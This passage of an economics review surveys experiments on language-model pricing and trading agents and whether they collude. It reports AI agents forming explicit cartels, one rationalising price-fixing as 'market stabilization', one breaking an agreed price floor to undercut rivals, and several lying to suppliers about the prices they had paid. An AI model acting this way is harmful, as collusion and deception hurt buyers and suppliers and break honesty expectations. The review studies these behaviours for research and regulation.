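The GPT-5.2 runs date from February 2026, two years after the originals, so the result isn't specific to an old model. But the newer agents didn't coordinate their prices well. They earned 27.2, while two sellers that always charged 1.79 would each earn about 32.5. Some of the agents must have charged too much, or very different prices from their rivals.

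In the third experiment, Fish and colleagues told the agents that early profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, yet prices hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes more often than before. Prices also stayed high when demand was random and when the two products differed in quality. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, also found prices above the competitive level in a two-seller market, but outcomes differed between English and Portuguese instructions.

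### Planting a thought about price wars

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents avoided price cuts for fear of starting a price war. The agents' notes offer some support, since 221 of the 239 sentences that mention a price war are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But the notes contain over 88,000 sentences, so price wars rarely came up. A model's written reasons may also have little to do with the price it picks.

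To test whether the notes affect prices, the researchers reset a finished run to one of its early periods. They replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from another run, and erased its other notes in case these contradicted the new plan. The model then chose its price again with the same market history. They repeated this with three different sentences, for both agents, in 12 periods of each of the 42 runs, for a total of 3,024 trials.

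The planted sentence raised the price by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive price and the cartel price. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the sales text. It was smaller, 0.020, for agents with the profit text, presumably because they were already cautious about cutting prices.

A second set of trials helps rule out the possibility that erasing the other notes explains the whole price change. In these trials, the researchers erased the same notes but planted sentences about undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. Because the erasure was identical in both sets, the difference of 0.077 between them must come from the planted sentences. The written reasoning therefore influences the price, at least in the first periods of a run.

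Fish and colleagues also looked at how the agents reacted to each other in periods 101 to 300. They fitted this equation:

price now = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

With the profit text, a was 0.48 and b was 0.10, compared with 0.28 and 0.02 with the sales text. The positive b means agents tended to lower their price after a rival lowered its own, and the positive a means the reaction faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments that was stronger with the profit text.

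However, the reactions are small. If a rival permanently cuts its price by 0.10, the equation implies that an agent with the profit text cuts its own price by 0.01 in the next period and by 0.02 in the long run. A seller interested only in the next period's profit would cut by about 0.04. At the estimated rate of reaction, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.80 to 1.60 would raise its profit from about 32.7 to 34.7, even after its rival had fully reacted.

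So the agents may have been avoiding a price war that their rivals would never have started. In that case, the agents reached cartel-like prices without enforced collusion. The equation can't show whether this happened, because it averages over everyday price changes, and an agent might react more strongly to a large, sudden cut.

### Patience, data and the number of sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether high prices survive when the two sellers differ. They used the same market and a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, and wrote a discount factor into each agent's instructions. They ran each variant ten times. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

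| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient (discount factor 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| One patient, one with a discount factor of 0 | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Both with a discount factor of 0 | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |

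Patience clearly mattered, although it had made no difference to the agents of Fish and colleagues. The two instructions differ greatly, since a seller that prefers early profit can still give next month's profit a lot of weight, while a discount factor of 0 gives it none.

Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of data with a standard model of collusion. Let C be a seller's profit at the shared high price, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, N its profit under competition, and ρ the probability that its rival notices. If the rival responds by competing for good, undercutting doesn't pay as long as the discount factor is at least

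(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In this market, with a shared price of 1.80, C is 32.7, D is at most 36.4 and N is 22.3. The required discount factor is 0.26 if the rival always notices a price cut and 0.78 if it notices one time in ten. If it never notices, no discount factor is high enough. The agent without price data still had some evidence of undercutting, since its own sales fell whenever its rival undercut it.

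In a repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per variant, two patient agents charged 2.31 on average. Keppo and colleagues report this as 57 percent above the competitive price, but it is also far above the cartel price. If both sellers charged 2.31, each would earn 23.9, barely more than under competition. The average price fell to 2.00 when one agent was impatient and to 2.09 when one lacked price data. Keppo and colleagues describe this as weaker collusion, but two sellers that both charge 2.00 earn 33.3 each, almost exactly what each would earn in a cartel. Making the agents different lowered prices for customers but brought the sellers closer to the cartel outcome.

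Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers in the original experiment, and reported prices 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. These percentages compare every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so they understate the increase in the larger markets. The last two columns correct for this using the same demand formula.

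| Sellers | Price | Increase as reported | Competitive price | Cartel price | Corrected increase | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

Four sellers raised prices by about the same percentage as two did. Five still overcharged by at least 15 percent, and probably by more, because that figure is based on the lowest price in the final period, not the average. Agreement took longer with more sellers. Two agents needed 195 periods on average, four needed 542, and five never met the criterion for agreement.

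The three sellers may have reached the exact cartel price partly by chance, because language models tend to choose round numbers and the cartel price for three sellers in this market is 2.00.

### Four commercial models in one market

Competing firms may well buy pricing agents built on different companies' models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a larger version of the same market and used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. The instructions were a shortened version of the profit text. Lee tested markets in which all four sellers used the same model, markets in which two sellers used one model and two used another, and markets in which each seller used a different model. Each market was run 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

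| Models in the market | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
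| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The competitive price with four sellers is 1.33 and the cartel price is 2.05. Sellers in the GPT-only markets earned little because prices in most of those markets drifted far above the cartel price and they lost customers. Four of the 20 Gemini markets had a similar problem because all the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00. Customers in both kinds of market were worse off on average than they would have been under a cartel.

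Gemini agents did the most to raise prices. They opened at 3.00 in every run, while Claude agents always opened at 2.50, and both mostly stopped adjusting after about 30 periods. A market with Gemini agents therefore tended to settle at a higher price. The opening prices may depend on the price limits in the instructions, which were 0 and 5, since 2.50 is exactly the midpoint. Lee didn't test other limits.

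The models that raised prices did not profit the most. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT sellers. When Gemini met DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That small difference gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. Fish and colleagues likewise found that an agent with the profit text charged more and earned less than a competitor with the sales text.

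Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price high and the others sell more by charging slightly less. Leading can still be worthwhile. Two Gemini sellers facing two DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.59, while in a market of four DeepSeek sellers each seller had 0.24. Replacing both Gemini agents with the more profitable DeepSeek agents would therefore have reduced their owners' profits.

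The leaders rarely punished rivals for undercutting them. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18 percent. Most of these undercuts were ordinary price moves rather than forced deviations, but the low rates suggest that something other than retaliation kept prices up.

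The agents' notes also cast doubt on fear of price wars as a general explanation for high prices. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 percent of their notes and Claude agents in 4 percent, yet the Claude markets were much more profitable. DeepSeek agents undercut each other often, so they may have written about price wars because they were in one. The sentences that Fish and colleagues planted show what happens when a given model's notes change, but they do little to explain why one model charges more than another.

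### Whether mixing agents lowers prices

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents usually weaken collusion and suggest that regulators encourage variety. Lee finds that mixing models has no consistent effect. Much of the disagreement arises because Keppo and colleagues changed the sellers' goals or information, while Lee kept these the same and changed the model. In their experiment most similar to Lee's, Keppo and colleagues paired models of different sizes and also found almost no change in price, although agreement took more than twice as long.

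The two studies also use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare a patient and an impatient agent with two patient ones, and find that the price falls from 1.80 to 1.62. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the unmixed markets. Two impatient agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment charged 1.47, so Lee's baseline would be 1.64, the midpoint between 1.47 and 1.80. The mixed pair's price was only 0.02 below that. Replacing a patient agent with an impatient one lowered the price, but having two different agents added almost nothing to the reduction.

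One of Keppo and colleagues' results more directly supports the idea that variety among pricing agents limits collusion. When they paired a language model with a Q-learning program that had learned to collude with other Q-learning programs, the two never settled on stable prices. Prices ended 2 percent above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8 percent above it if the program was still learning. These figures again use the lower of the two final prices, so they make the market look somewhat more competitive than it was.

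Lee's best evidence that variety lowers profits is the market with all four models, where the profit index was only 0.02. But that market included a GPT agent, and the three two-model markets with GPT agents averaged 0.07. Lee did not run a market with only the other three models, so the low profits could come from the GPT agent as easily as from variety. The increases in markets with Gemini are also uncertain, since none remains statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

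Lee's reading is safer when firms give similar instructions to different companies' models. Mixing models can lower prices, but it can also bring together an agent that starts with a high price and one that follows it, as in the markets with Gemini and Claude, where the index reached 0.92.

### What the agent sees and how often it decides

Whether agents keep prices high may also depend on how a firm connects the model to its market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this with identical products, where the cheapest seller takes all the customers and the competitive price is close to cost. Agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a price every period. In a second arrangement, the agent received a summary of its own past profits every 25 periods and returned probabilities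 for different prices, which a simple program then used to draw prices at random. Two such agents moved towards the competitive price.

This second arrangement needs one call to the model instead of 25. It differs from the first in several ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered most. Hiding rivals' prices is a plausible candidate, given what happened when Keppo and colleagues hid them from one agent.

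Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw all prices with one that saw only its own results. The first repeatedly set a very high price, and the second learned to charge somewhat less and take the customers. Occasionally the first agent briefly cut its price to win sales, then raised it again. Prices could stay above cost for both sellers without ever settling, so a test that checks only for stable prices would miss this pattern.

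Firms have a reason to adopt these agents even if their rivals don't. In the same study, language models earned more than standard learning programs, largely because the standard programs spend a long time experimenting. The advantage mostly disappeared against programs that could calculate what every other price would have earned.

### Instructions tuned for profit

Researchers wrote the instructions by hand in most of these experiments, but firms can also have software rewrite them. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two sellers the same additional guidance, which was blank at first. After each round of simulated markets, another language model read both sellers' complete records and revised the guidance to improve profit. Tian told this model not to turn the guidance into a secret channel between the sellers.

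After three rounds, total profit had not changed significantly, but each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn in a cartel. For example, if a cartel would give each seller 34, profits of 38 and 22 are on average 8 away from that figure, while profits of 30 and 30 are 4 away, although both pairs total 60. Prices also became steadier, and the guidance worked similarly in markets with different demand. By then, it recommended keeping a stable discount relative to the rival's price and avoiding ties.

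The evidence for better coordination is a single comparison between the first and last rounds, with a p-value of 0.03. The set-up also favours coordination. Both sellers use the same guidance, and the model that revises it is given both sellers' accounts, so there is no incentive to help one at the other's expense. Competing firms would be in the same position if they bought agents from a vendor that tuned one set of instructions on all its customers' results. A firm that tuned its own instructions against a rival might instead get an agent that undercuts the rival.

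### Rivals that use the same model

A shared vendor can also raise prices by retraining the model. In *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026), two sellers take price recommendations from the same language model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and a setting called output fidelity determines how closely its recommendations follow that tendency. The vendor periodically retrains the model, which changes the tendency.

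The two employers who can pay 20 or 24 illustrate how this could work, although Cao and Hu's own model concerns selling prices. Each employer earns 500 if both pay 20 and 300 if both pay 24. If they differ, the one that pays 24 earns 600 and the other earns nothing. Suppose the shared model leans towards 20 on half of all days and towards 24 on the rest, and each employer receives the wage it leans towards with probability 0.9. The two recommendations then match 82 percent of the time. Paying 20 looks more profitable in the records once they match more than 75 percent of the time, so a vendor that retrains the model on profits will make it lean towards 20 more often. If the probability is 0.8, the recommendations match only 68 percent of the time, and retraining pushes the wage up instead. The vendor makes the same mistake as sellers whose price experiments coincide.

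Cao and Hu prove that competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome below a critical level of fidelity. Above that level, either competitive or high prices can last, and which one does depends on the model's initial tendency. In the employers' example with a fidelity of 0.9, a model that leans towards 20 on only a tenth of days produces averages of 250 for paying 20 and 333 for paying 24, so retraining removes the tendency. With perfect fidelity, any initial mixture of the two recommendations ends in full collusion.

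Vendors usually want reproducible answers, so ordinary engineering choices can push fidelity above the critical level. Infrequent retraining adds to the risk because each update then uses more data, which reduces the random variation that might otherwise have returned the market to competition. Even in the high-price state, the model occasionally recommends a low price, so the sellers' records would not look like those of a cartel with a fixed price.

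This mechanism works only if the vendor retrains its model on its customers' results. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of the training data, so the mechanism can't explain the high prices in their experiment.

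## Experiments with language-model agents that bid, trade and negotiate

Language models can also bid in auctions, decide how much to produce and bargain with suppliers by email. In some experiments the agents see only bids and outcomes, so any collusion has to be tacit. In others, rivals can write to each other, so an agent can propose a cartel, and the economic question is whether the others accept and keep to it. The messages also matter legally, because they can prove an agreement.

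### Bidding without messages

Fish and colleagues also tested language models in first-price auctions, where Q-learning bidders had settled on low bids after long training. They report results similar to those of their pricing experiments, which in an auction means bids below the competitive level.

Bidders in these auctions are buyers, as employers are, so the auctions are closer to wage-setting than the pricing experiments are. Employers may find it easier to keep pay low than bidders do to keep bids low, because they gain less by deviating. In the auction for an item worth 1, a bidder could nearly double its profit by raising its bid from 0.30 to 0.35, while an employer on the labour platform of Dawid and colleagues gains at most 20 percent in the period when it departs from the cartel wage.

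### Splitting up two products

Competitors can also collude by dividing a market so that each has part of it to itself. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two language-model agents each run a firm that could make the same two products. Every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make. The price of a product was 100 minus half the total quantity made of it. In the main version, a unit of product A cost one firm 40 and the other 50, and the costs were reversed for product B. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and saw data from the previous 15 rounds.

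The formula implies these benchmarks:

| | Competitive benchmark | Cartel benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Low-cost firm's share of each product | 64% | 100% |

In what Lin and colleagues call a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product. Customers' surplus, the gap between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73 percent of the competitive level. That corresponds to a price of about 68.8, or a collusion index of 0.81.

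Lower costs give each firm a reason to specialise without colluding, but they can't fully explain why the agents divided the market. GPT-4.1 agents did so even when the costs were 49 and 50, where competing firms would have sold almost equal amounts of each product. Specialising doesn't by itself harm customers, since a firm alone in a market can still produce as much as two would. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the products, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt customers.

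Once an agent had left a product, it never came back. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. By the same formula, a firm that returned with 20 units would add 200 to its profit of 1,800 for that round. If its rival then competed permanently, the firm's profit would fall to 1,444 per round, so returning would be unprofitable at any discount factor above 0.36. Fear of retaliation would therefore be reasonable, but because no agent returned, the runs don't show whether the rival would have retaliated. Alternatively, after 15 rounds away from a product, an agent's market data no longer included its sales of that product, so it may not have considered returning unless its own notes mentioned the product.

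Employers could divide a labour market in a similar way, each recruiting in a different town or occupation. Pay could then fall without the employers matching each other's wages, so a test that looked only for similar wages would miss it.

### Sellers with a message channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers, all language models, trade metal for 30 rounds. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. The market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair trades at the average of its bid and ask. Each agent could trade one lot of metal per round, worth 80 to every seller and 100 to every buyer. In the standard version, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The researchers told the agents to maximize profit and didn't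 suggest using the messages to collude.

The researchers ran ten sessions with messages and ten without, using GPT-4.1. With messages, sellers' asking prices were consistently above 90 and grew more alike. Without messages, asking prices fell to 90 or below after the first ten rounds. A second model, which read the sellers' private reasoning, also found more attempts to coordinate in the sessions with messages.

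The higher asking prices did not increase the sellers' profits. The last column below is a rough estimate of the number of trades, calculated by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average margin. At most 150 trades were possible.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
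| Messages, with oversight | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, with both | 96.16 | 450 | 28 |

When sellers could send messages, they seem to have held out for high prices and lost nearly half their trades. On these estimates, the buyers' total gain fell from about 980 to about 410, far more than the sellers' did. The sellers' loss is uncertain because their profits without messages varied widely between sessions and the confidence intervals overlap. Agrawal and colleagues add that sellers with messages turned more of their high asking prices into profit towards the end, so a longer game might have favoured them.

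The choice of 90 as the competitive price is also questionable. Five sellers would accept anything above 80 and five buyers would pay anything below 100, so every price in between clears the market. The midpoint is a natural compromise, but competition doesn't require it. If an average above 90 suggested that the sellers were colluding, the average of 87.71 without messages would suggest that the buyers were. The differences between the conditions are therefore more informative than whether a price is above or below 90.

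To test the effect of pressure to earn more, Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the CEO warning that management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades, and that sellers without healthy margins would be "decommissioned". Sellers coordinated from the start and trades averaged 96.26, but only about 23 trades took place, by the estimate above. This is weak evidence that pressure causes collusion, because sellers were told they would be judged on price per trade and not total profit, so even a seller with no interest in a cartel had good reason to refuse low offers.

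In the oversight condition, the researchers told sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of any seller caught colluding. Average prices fell to 86.24. When sellers also received the CEO's message, the warning barely changed prices. An agent given both a compliance rule and a demanding margin target may put the target first.

Prices also varied with the model the sellers used. In a separate set of sessions, the average trade price was 91.44 when all sellers used GPT-4.1 and 88.63 when all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more willing to compromise with buyers. With three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers, the average was 89.37 and the sellers' total profit was the largest, although the confidence intervals for profit overlap here as well.

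### A chat that nobody had to use

Agents in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, could communicate more freely. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, and the price of each trade was again the midpoint between the matched bid and ask. Each agent could stay silent or send private messages to any other, using a system described in the prompt as similar to WhatsApp.

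The prompt told each agent to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session" and did not mention coordination. It also told the agent that it was acting "solely as an execution algorithm" and that a separate system handled risk checks. An agent could take this to mean that obeying competition law was somebody else's job, so the wording is not entirely neutral.

Sellers often used the chat to propose minimum prices, and some took turns at getting the best bid. In one game, Grok 4 proposed that the first seller ask 67 and the other two 68. OpenAI's model o3 then read the logs and gave each agent's conduct an illegality score out of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 varied widely:

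| Model | Share of games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 19% |

These figures show how illegal the conversations looked when rated by another model, which was also one of the models tested. They don't measure the harm to buyers, since the post doesn't compare prices with those in games without chat. Some games also included different models, so a model's score may depend partly on the models it played with.

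The scores also mix agreements among sellers with agreements between a seller and a buyer. When the researchers stopped sellers from writing to each other and buyers from writing to each other, the published examples still scored 9 or 10. In these examples, a seller and a buyer had coordinated their offers. Claude Opus 4, for example, asked 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. This undermines a sealed auction, because the pair can get ahead of everyone else in the matching. But buyers and sellers agree on prices in most markets, and the seller may be undercutting its rivals. An agreement among sellers to ask at least 70, however, is a cartel in the ordinary sense. The post's evidence for cartels therefore comes more from the quoted messages than from the scores.

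### Price floors among newer models

More recent models also form cartels when they can talk to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, all with the same wholesale cost and each pursuing its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

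When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices alone don't establish it, because sellers of identical goods with the same costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition, at or near cost. Anthropic doesn't report how much these agents charged above cost, which is the figure that would settle the question.

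Anthropic attributes the collusion to how similarly the agents behave. In a prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, this similarity lowered everyone's reward because they all settled on one strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment. So agents that behave alike may agree on a price floor quickly and also abandon it together.

The fullest record of cartels among recent models comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported an early cartel that formed around Claude Opus 4.6 and raised the price of bottled water to $3.

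Later models differed widely in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, and GPT-5.5 accepted none.

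Part of the difference is that Fable 5 wrote about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high. Fable 5 colluded despite knowing that price-fixing was illegal. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered a pricing agreement that it could describe as "market stabilization". Fable 5 knew it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to apply to real businesses. In another passage it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real, and it might have taken the law more seriously if they had been.

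Agents that agree on a price do not always keep to it. In an Arena game that TechCrunch reported and Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to sell drinks that all three bought at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If every customer bought from whichever agent charged least, Sol would go from earning 65 cents a bottle on a third of the customers to earning 64 cents on all of them, nearly tripling its profit. Agents that collude through messages therefore still need a way to deter cheating, as agents that collude silently do. Messages can also help a cheater by getting rivals to raise their prices first.

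Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports no collusion by any of the three newer models. Opus 5.5 considered colluding and rejected the idea about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so it made money without colluding.

A capable language model's willingness to form cartels can therefore disappear from one version to the next. But the three models played only against one another in these four games, so the results don't show how they would respond to a rival like Fable 5 that keeps proposing a cartel.

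### Buying stock and hiring workers

The agents running the vending machines also have to buy stock, which is a simple form of procurement. In the solo runs, with no rival buyer, the agents pushed purchase prices down by lying. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda but told another that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price. It also multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. Andon Labs caught GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lying to suppliers as well.

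A single buyer can thus get a lower price through deception, without a cartel. Detecting a cartel among buyers would require comparing agents that buy alone with agents that face rival buyers for the same limited supply. The vending-machine cartels described above all concerned the prices customers pay.

The LessWrong experiment contains a hint of collusion among buyers. Grok 3 Beta asked a buyer whether it was interested in "coordinating bids" around a value of 65, and o3 interpreted this as an attempt to recruit rival buyers. Agrawal and colleagues also used language models as buyers but varied only the sellers' messages. Running the same market with and without buyers' messages would directly test whether communication lowers what buyers pay.

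None of these experiments has language models compete as employers. Another of Anthropic's tests includes hiring decisions, but its four agents cooperate, pooling what they know to choose between two options. In a test of collusion between employers, each agent would have its own vacancies, and workers could accept, refuse or leave. Researchers would also need to check whether the agents agree not to recruit each other's staff, a way of holding down pay that has no close equivalent in a vending-machine market.

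## Tests that tell enforced collusion from other causes

Two employers may both pay a wage of 20 because each fears the other's response to a raise, or because neither has learned that a raise would be profitable. The shared wage, or an index calculated from it, can't distinguish these causes. Observing how the employers react to each other doesn't distinguish them either. Tran and Yu gave gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the pricing instructions of Fish and colleagues but told it to care only about the current period, which left it no reason to punish a rival. Its prices still followed its rival's previous price with a coefficient of 0.21, about twice what Fish and colleagues had found for GPT-4. Ordinary competition can produce this pattern, because a seller's most profitable price falls when a rival cuts its price.

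### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu's audit creates the deviation that ordinary records lack. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81. The researchers copy the market, including both agents' histories, notes and future random draws. In the copy, they cut one seller's price by 10 percent, to 1.63, for a single period. The agents then choose freely in both versions. Because the two versions share their random draws, a later difference in the rival's price should come from the cut. This pairing is less exact for models that run on OpenAI's servers. Even without a forced cut, their answers in the two versions matched in only 23 to 45 percent of calls, which makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them.

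The audit measures the rival's response as the fall in its price in the next period divided by the size of the cut. A rival that stays at 1.81 has a response of 0, and one that drops to 1.63 has a response of 1. A rival that maximises only its current profit would drop to about 1.73, a response of 0.43. Tran and Yu call the response punishment only if it is clearly above this baseline and the cut is unprofitable once profits in the following periods are included.

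The researchers used two further checks to avoid misreading the result. They ran the audit on agents that they had told to punish, and the audit flagged them. They also multiplied all prices and costs by ten. This changes nothing economically, so if an agent's index shifts, the agent is following a rule tied to particular numbers.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, Q-learning programs responded to a rival's forced price cut by cutting their own price 1.3 times as much, and the rival lost money. They also cut their price when a rival was forced to raise its price. So they seem to punish any departure from the usual pattern, not just undercutting.

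The same kind of program did not punish in a market where two traders know what an asset is worth and place orders for it. Large orders move the price against both traders, so a cartel would trade less. The Q-learning traders held back enough to get 86 percent of the way to the cartel benchmark. But when the researchers forced one to trade more, its rival didn't react, and the first trader gained an amount equal to 23 percent of one period's competitive profit. Tran and Yu trace the restraint to a learning error. Random price movements sometimes make a large order look worse than it is, and the program then stops trying it. Programs that ignored future profit traded even less.

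### What small models learn from their training rivals

Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the answers that earned more profit. The model trained against one of three rivals: a copy of itself, a program that always repeated the model's last price, or a cheater. The cheater undercut the cartel price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of periods, unless the model fought a costly price war against it. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and forced a 10 percent price cut. The table shows the first training run of each kind.

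| Trained against | Price index | Profit relative to competition | Rival's response | Deviator's gain, in periods of competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that repeats its price | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The agent trained against its own copy learned to charge its cost plus 0.50 whatever its rival did. It still added 0.50 when prices were ten times higher and the competitive markup would have been 4.73.

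The other two agents both charged 2.00, twice their cost and slightly above the cartel price. At that price each seller earns 33.3 in a market of 100 customers, and one that cuts to 1.80 earns 42.1 if its rival keeps charging 2.00. The agent whose training rival copied its prices had learned that cuts are unprofitable, but it never learned to respond to a rival's cut because its rival never cut first. Two such agents keep prices high although either could profit by cutting. The agent trained against the cheater had learned to match cuts, which makes a 10 percent cut unprofitable. Only a pair of these agents enforces its high price, but both pairs have the same prices and profits, so those figures can't be used to tell them apart.

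Even this enforcement is fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and with so few runs the true share could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. Price cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable, and in two of the nine runs the copies undercut each other into a price war. None of the agents learned to answer a cheater with the price war that would have stopped it, although doing so would have been profitable. They had tried this only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers per run. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the agents learned to use them, but in three of four runs only in situations similar to the forced ones.

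The result matters most when competitors buy the same agent. A vendor might train the agent against aggressive rivals to make it robust, and its customers' copies could then keep prices high when they compete with one another, without anyone intending it.

### GPT-5.2 matches price cuts

Of the nine untrained language models that Tran and Yu tested as sellers, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Many of the others charged high prices because of the particular numbers they were given. The price index of Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 1.86 to 0.98 when all prices were ten times higher.

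GPT-5.2 played eight sessions of 100 periods with the profit-oriented instructions of Fish and colleagues. After a forced 10 percent price cut, its average response was 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a firm that maximises current profit. But only two sessions settled at cartel-like prices, with price indices of 0.75 and 0.88 and profits about 1.5 times the competitive level. In another, both sellers settled so far above the cartel price that they earned less than under competition. Average profit across all eight sessions was 1.14 times the competitive level, but the difference was not statistically significant. An agent can evidently be ready to punish a price cut but unable to reach a profitable agreement.

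The researchers then forced six more price cuts in each of the two cartel-like sessions, and the rival matched them in full. They rebuilt one of these sessions with the same prices, history and notes, but told the agents to care only about the current period. The response fell to 0.40, close to the baseline of 0.43 at that price. The notes still contained a rule to match price cuts, but GPT-5.2 followed it only when future profit counted.

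This is good but limited evidence that a language model enforced collusion without being trained or told to punish. The comparison rests on four forced cuts in one session, and Tran and Yu chose the two sessions after seeing their prices. The profit test could not have told collusion from other causes here, because the cuts lost about as much money when the rival cared only about the present. The deviator's own later prices had also changed. The conclusion therefore depends on the size of the rival's response.

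A negative result does not rule out enforced collusion. The forced cuts lasted one period, so the test would miss an agent that punishes only a long series of cuts, or only very large ones.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

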